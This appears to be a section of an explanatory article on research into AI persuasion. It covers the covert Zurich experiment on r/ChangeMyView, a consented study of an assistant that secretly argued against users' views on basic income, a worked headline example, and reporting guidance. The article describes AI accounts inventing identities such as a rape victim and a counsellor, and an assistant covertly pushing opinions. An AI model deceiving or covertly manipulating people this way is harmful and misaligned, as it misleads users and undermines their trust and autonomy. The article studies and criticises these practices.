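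The researchers had finished the experiment before they told the forum's moderators about it in March 2025. The outcry stopped them from publishing, though some accounts wrongly say it halted the experiment. On April 26, the moderators told users about the experiment in a statement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and profiled people without their consent. The university's ethics committee had authorised values-based arguments, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

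The committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* describes how Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The team decided not to publish its results.

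The moderators also released the AI's comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an LLM to label 1,532 of them and had people check samples of the labels. Of these comments, 43% included a claim about the writer's identity, such as a profession or a personal history, 65% appealed to first-hand experience, and 75% appealed to outside sources, such as laws or research. An AI has no first-hand experience, so false claims about who was speaking may partly explain its success. A person who invented the same life stories might have been just as persuasive.

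Jaidka and Ahmed's abstract lists confirmation bias first among the mental shortcuts the AI's comments exploited, but their detailed results rank it fifth of eight, in 24% of comments. They compare the AI with human commenters in earlier studies rather than in the same discussions. They also didn't examine which comments earned deltas, so they can describe the AI's tactics but can't tell whether those tactics worked.

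### Field evidence with consent

The Zurich researchers defended their secrecy by arguing that people who agree to take part in a study don't behave like the unsuspecting targets of a real manipulator. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests a way around this problem. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use a new AI assistant for about three months in 2026. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but the persuasion was covert.

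After four weeks of normal use, the assistant for one randomly chosen group began to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants kept the normal assistant for the remaining eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy. The covert arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On the question the researchers treated as a vote, the covert arguments produced a gain of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a gain of 21.

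The covert assistant had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When the subject came up, the assistant typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was building up. Users of the covert assistant found it slightly more biased than other users found theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

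Part of the tenfold gap comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert effect at the end of eight weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded to 36% of its initial size after a month, as it did for GPT-4o on British policies, it would be about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly four times the covert effect.

The experiment could still overstate or understate the harm from real assistants. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. When too few of these touched on basic income, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances for it to come up. A company might get fewer such chances. But it could also train its model to persuade, make it push harder, or influence people who had trusted their assistant for years.

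Some useful evidence comes from studying how people use chatbots, without testing persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Such figures show how often a chatbot has a chance to influence a vote. To learn what chatbots replace, Tappin suggests using methods from social media research, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people temporarily give up a service.

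Researchers can also ask a community before studying it. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, although they would have refused the Zurich study. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Such a test doesn't deceive the original posters, but it can't show whether they would have changed their minds.

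### Rewriting a headline

Suppose a newspaper headline reads "AI is 50% more persuasive". In the invented study behind it, researchers paid 1,500 British adults and randomly assigned them to discuss a congestion charge with a chatbot, read a campaign leaflet about the charge or have a neutral chat. Everyone rated their support for the charge from 0 to 100.

| Group | Support before | Support right after | Effect right after | Effect a month later |
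|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 50 | 51 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) |
| Leaflet | 50 | 55 | 4 points | 1.5 points |
| Chatbot | 50 | 57 | 6 points | 2 points |

The chatbot's effect was 6 points, which is 50% more than the leaflet's 4, after subtracting the neutral group's 1-point rise from both. Without the neutral group, the researchers would have compared rises of 7 and 5 points and reported 40%. The headline also doesn't mention the leaflet, so many readers will assume that the AI was more persuasive than a person.

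We can suppose that the chatbot's 2-point lead has a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.6. Even if the leaflet's effect were exactly 4 points, the relative gain could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. A month later, the lead is half a point, with an interval from −1.3 to 2.3, so we can't tell from the study whether the chatbot is still ahead.

A better headline would be "Chatbot beats leaflet by 2 points in paid study, but its lead may not last". The article could then begin: "A conversation with a chatbot raised British adults' support for a congestion charge by 6 points out of 100, and a campaign leaflet raised it by 4. The chatbot's 2-point lead could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 points, and it was no longer clear a month later. The researchers paid everyone to take part."

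### What to report

Well-reported studies can still contain errors that only show up in the data. The journal *Science* has issued an expression of concern about the 2024 study in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand used a chatbot to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The three had found inconsistencies in their public dataset and in how they had applied their participant screening rules. They say a new analysis, which the journal is evaluating, gives similar results. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who has reproduced the findings in two experiments of his own, wants journals to rerun authors' data and code before publishing a paper.

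- A paper should report each group's effect in points with its confidence interval, how the researchers recruited and paid people, how many dropped out, the exact model and its instructions, how widely individual results varied, and what remained at a later follow-up. It should come with the data and code, as far as participants' privacy allows.
- A press release should put the effect in points beside any percentage. It should also name the comparison group, describe who took part, say when the researchers measured the effect, and mention any instruction to persuade or mislead.
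- A policy brief should estimate how many people would meet the AI in ordinary use and what it would replace. It should give a range for the lasting effect, and cover accidental errors and rare, severe harms as well as deliberate persuasion.
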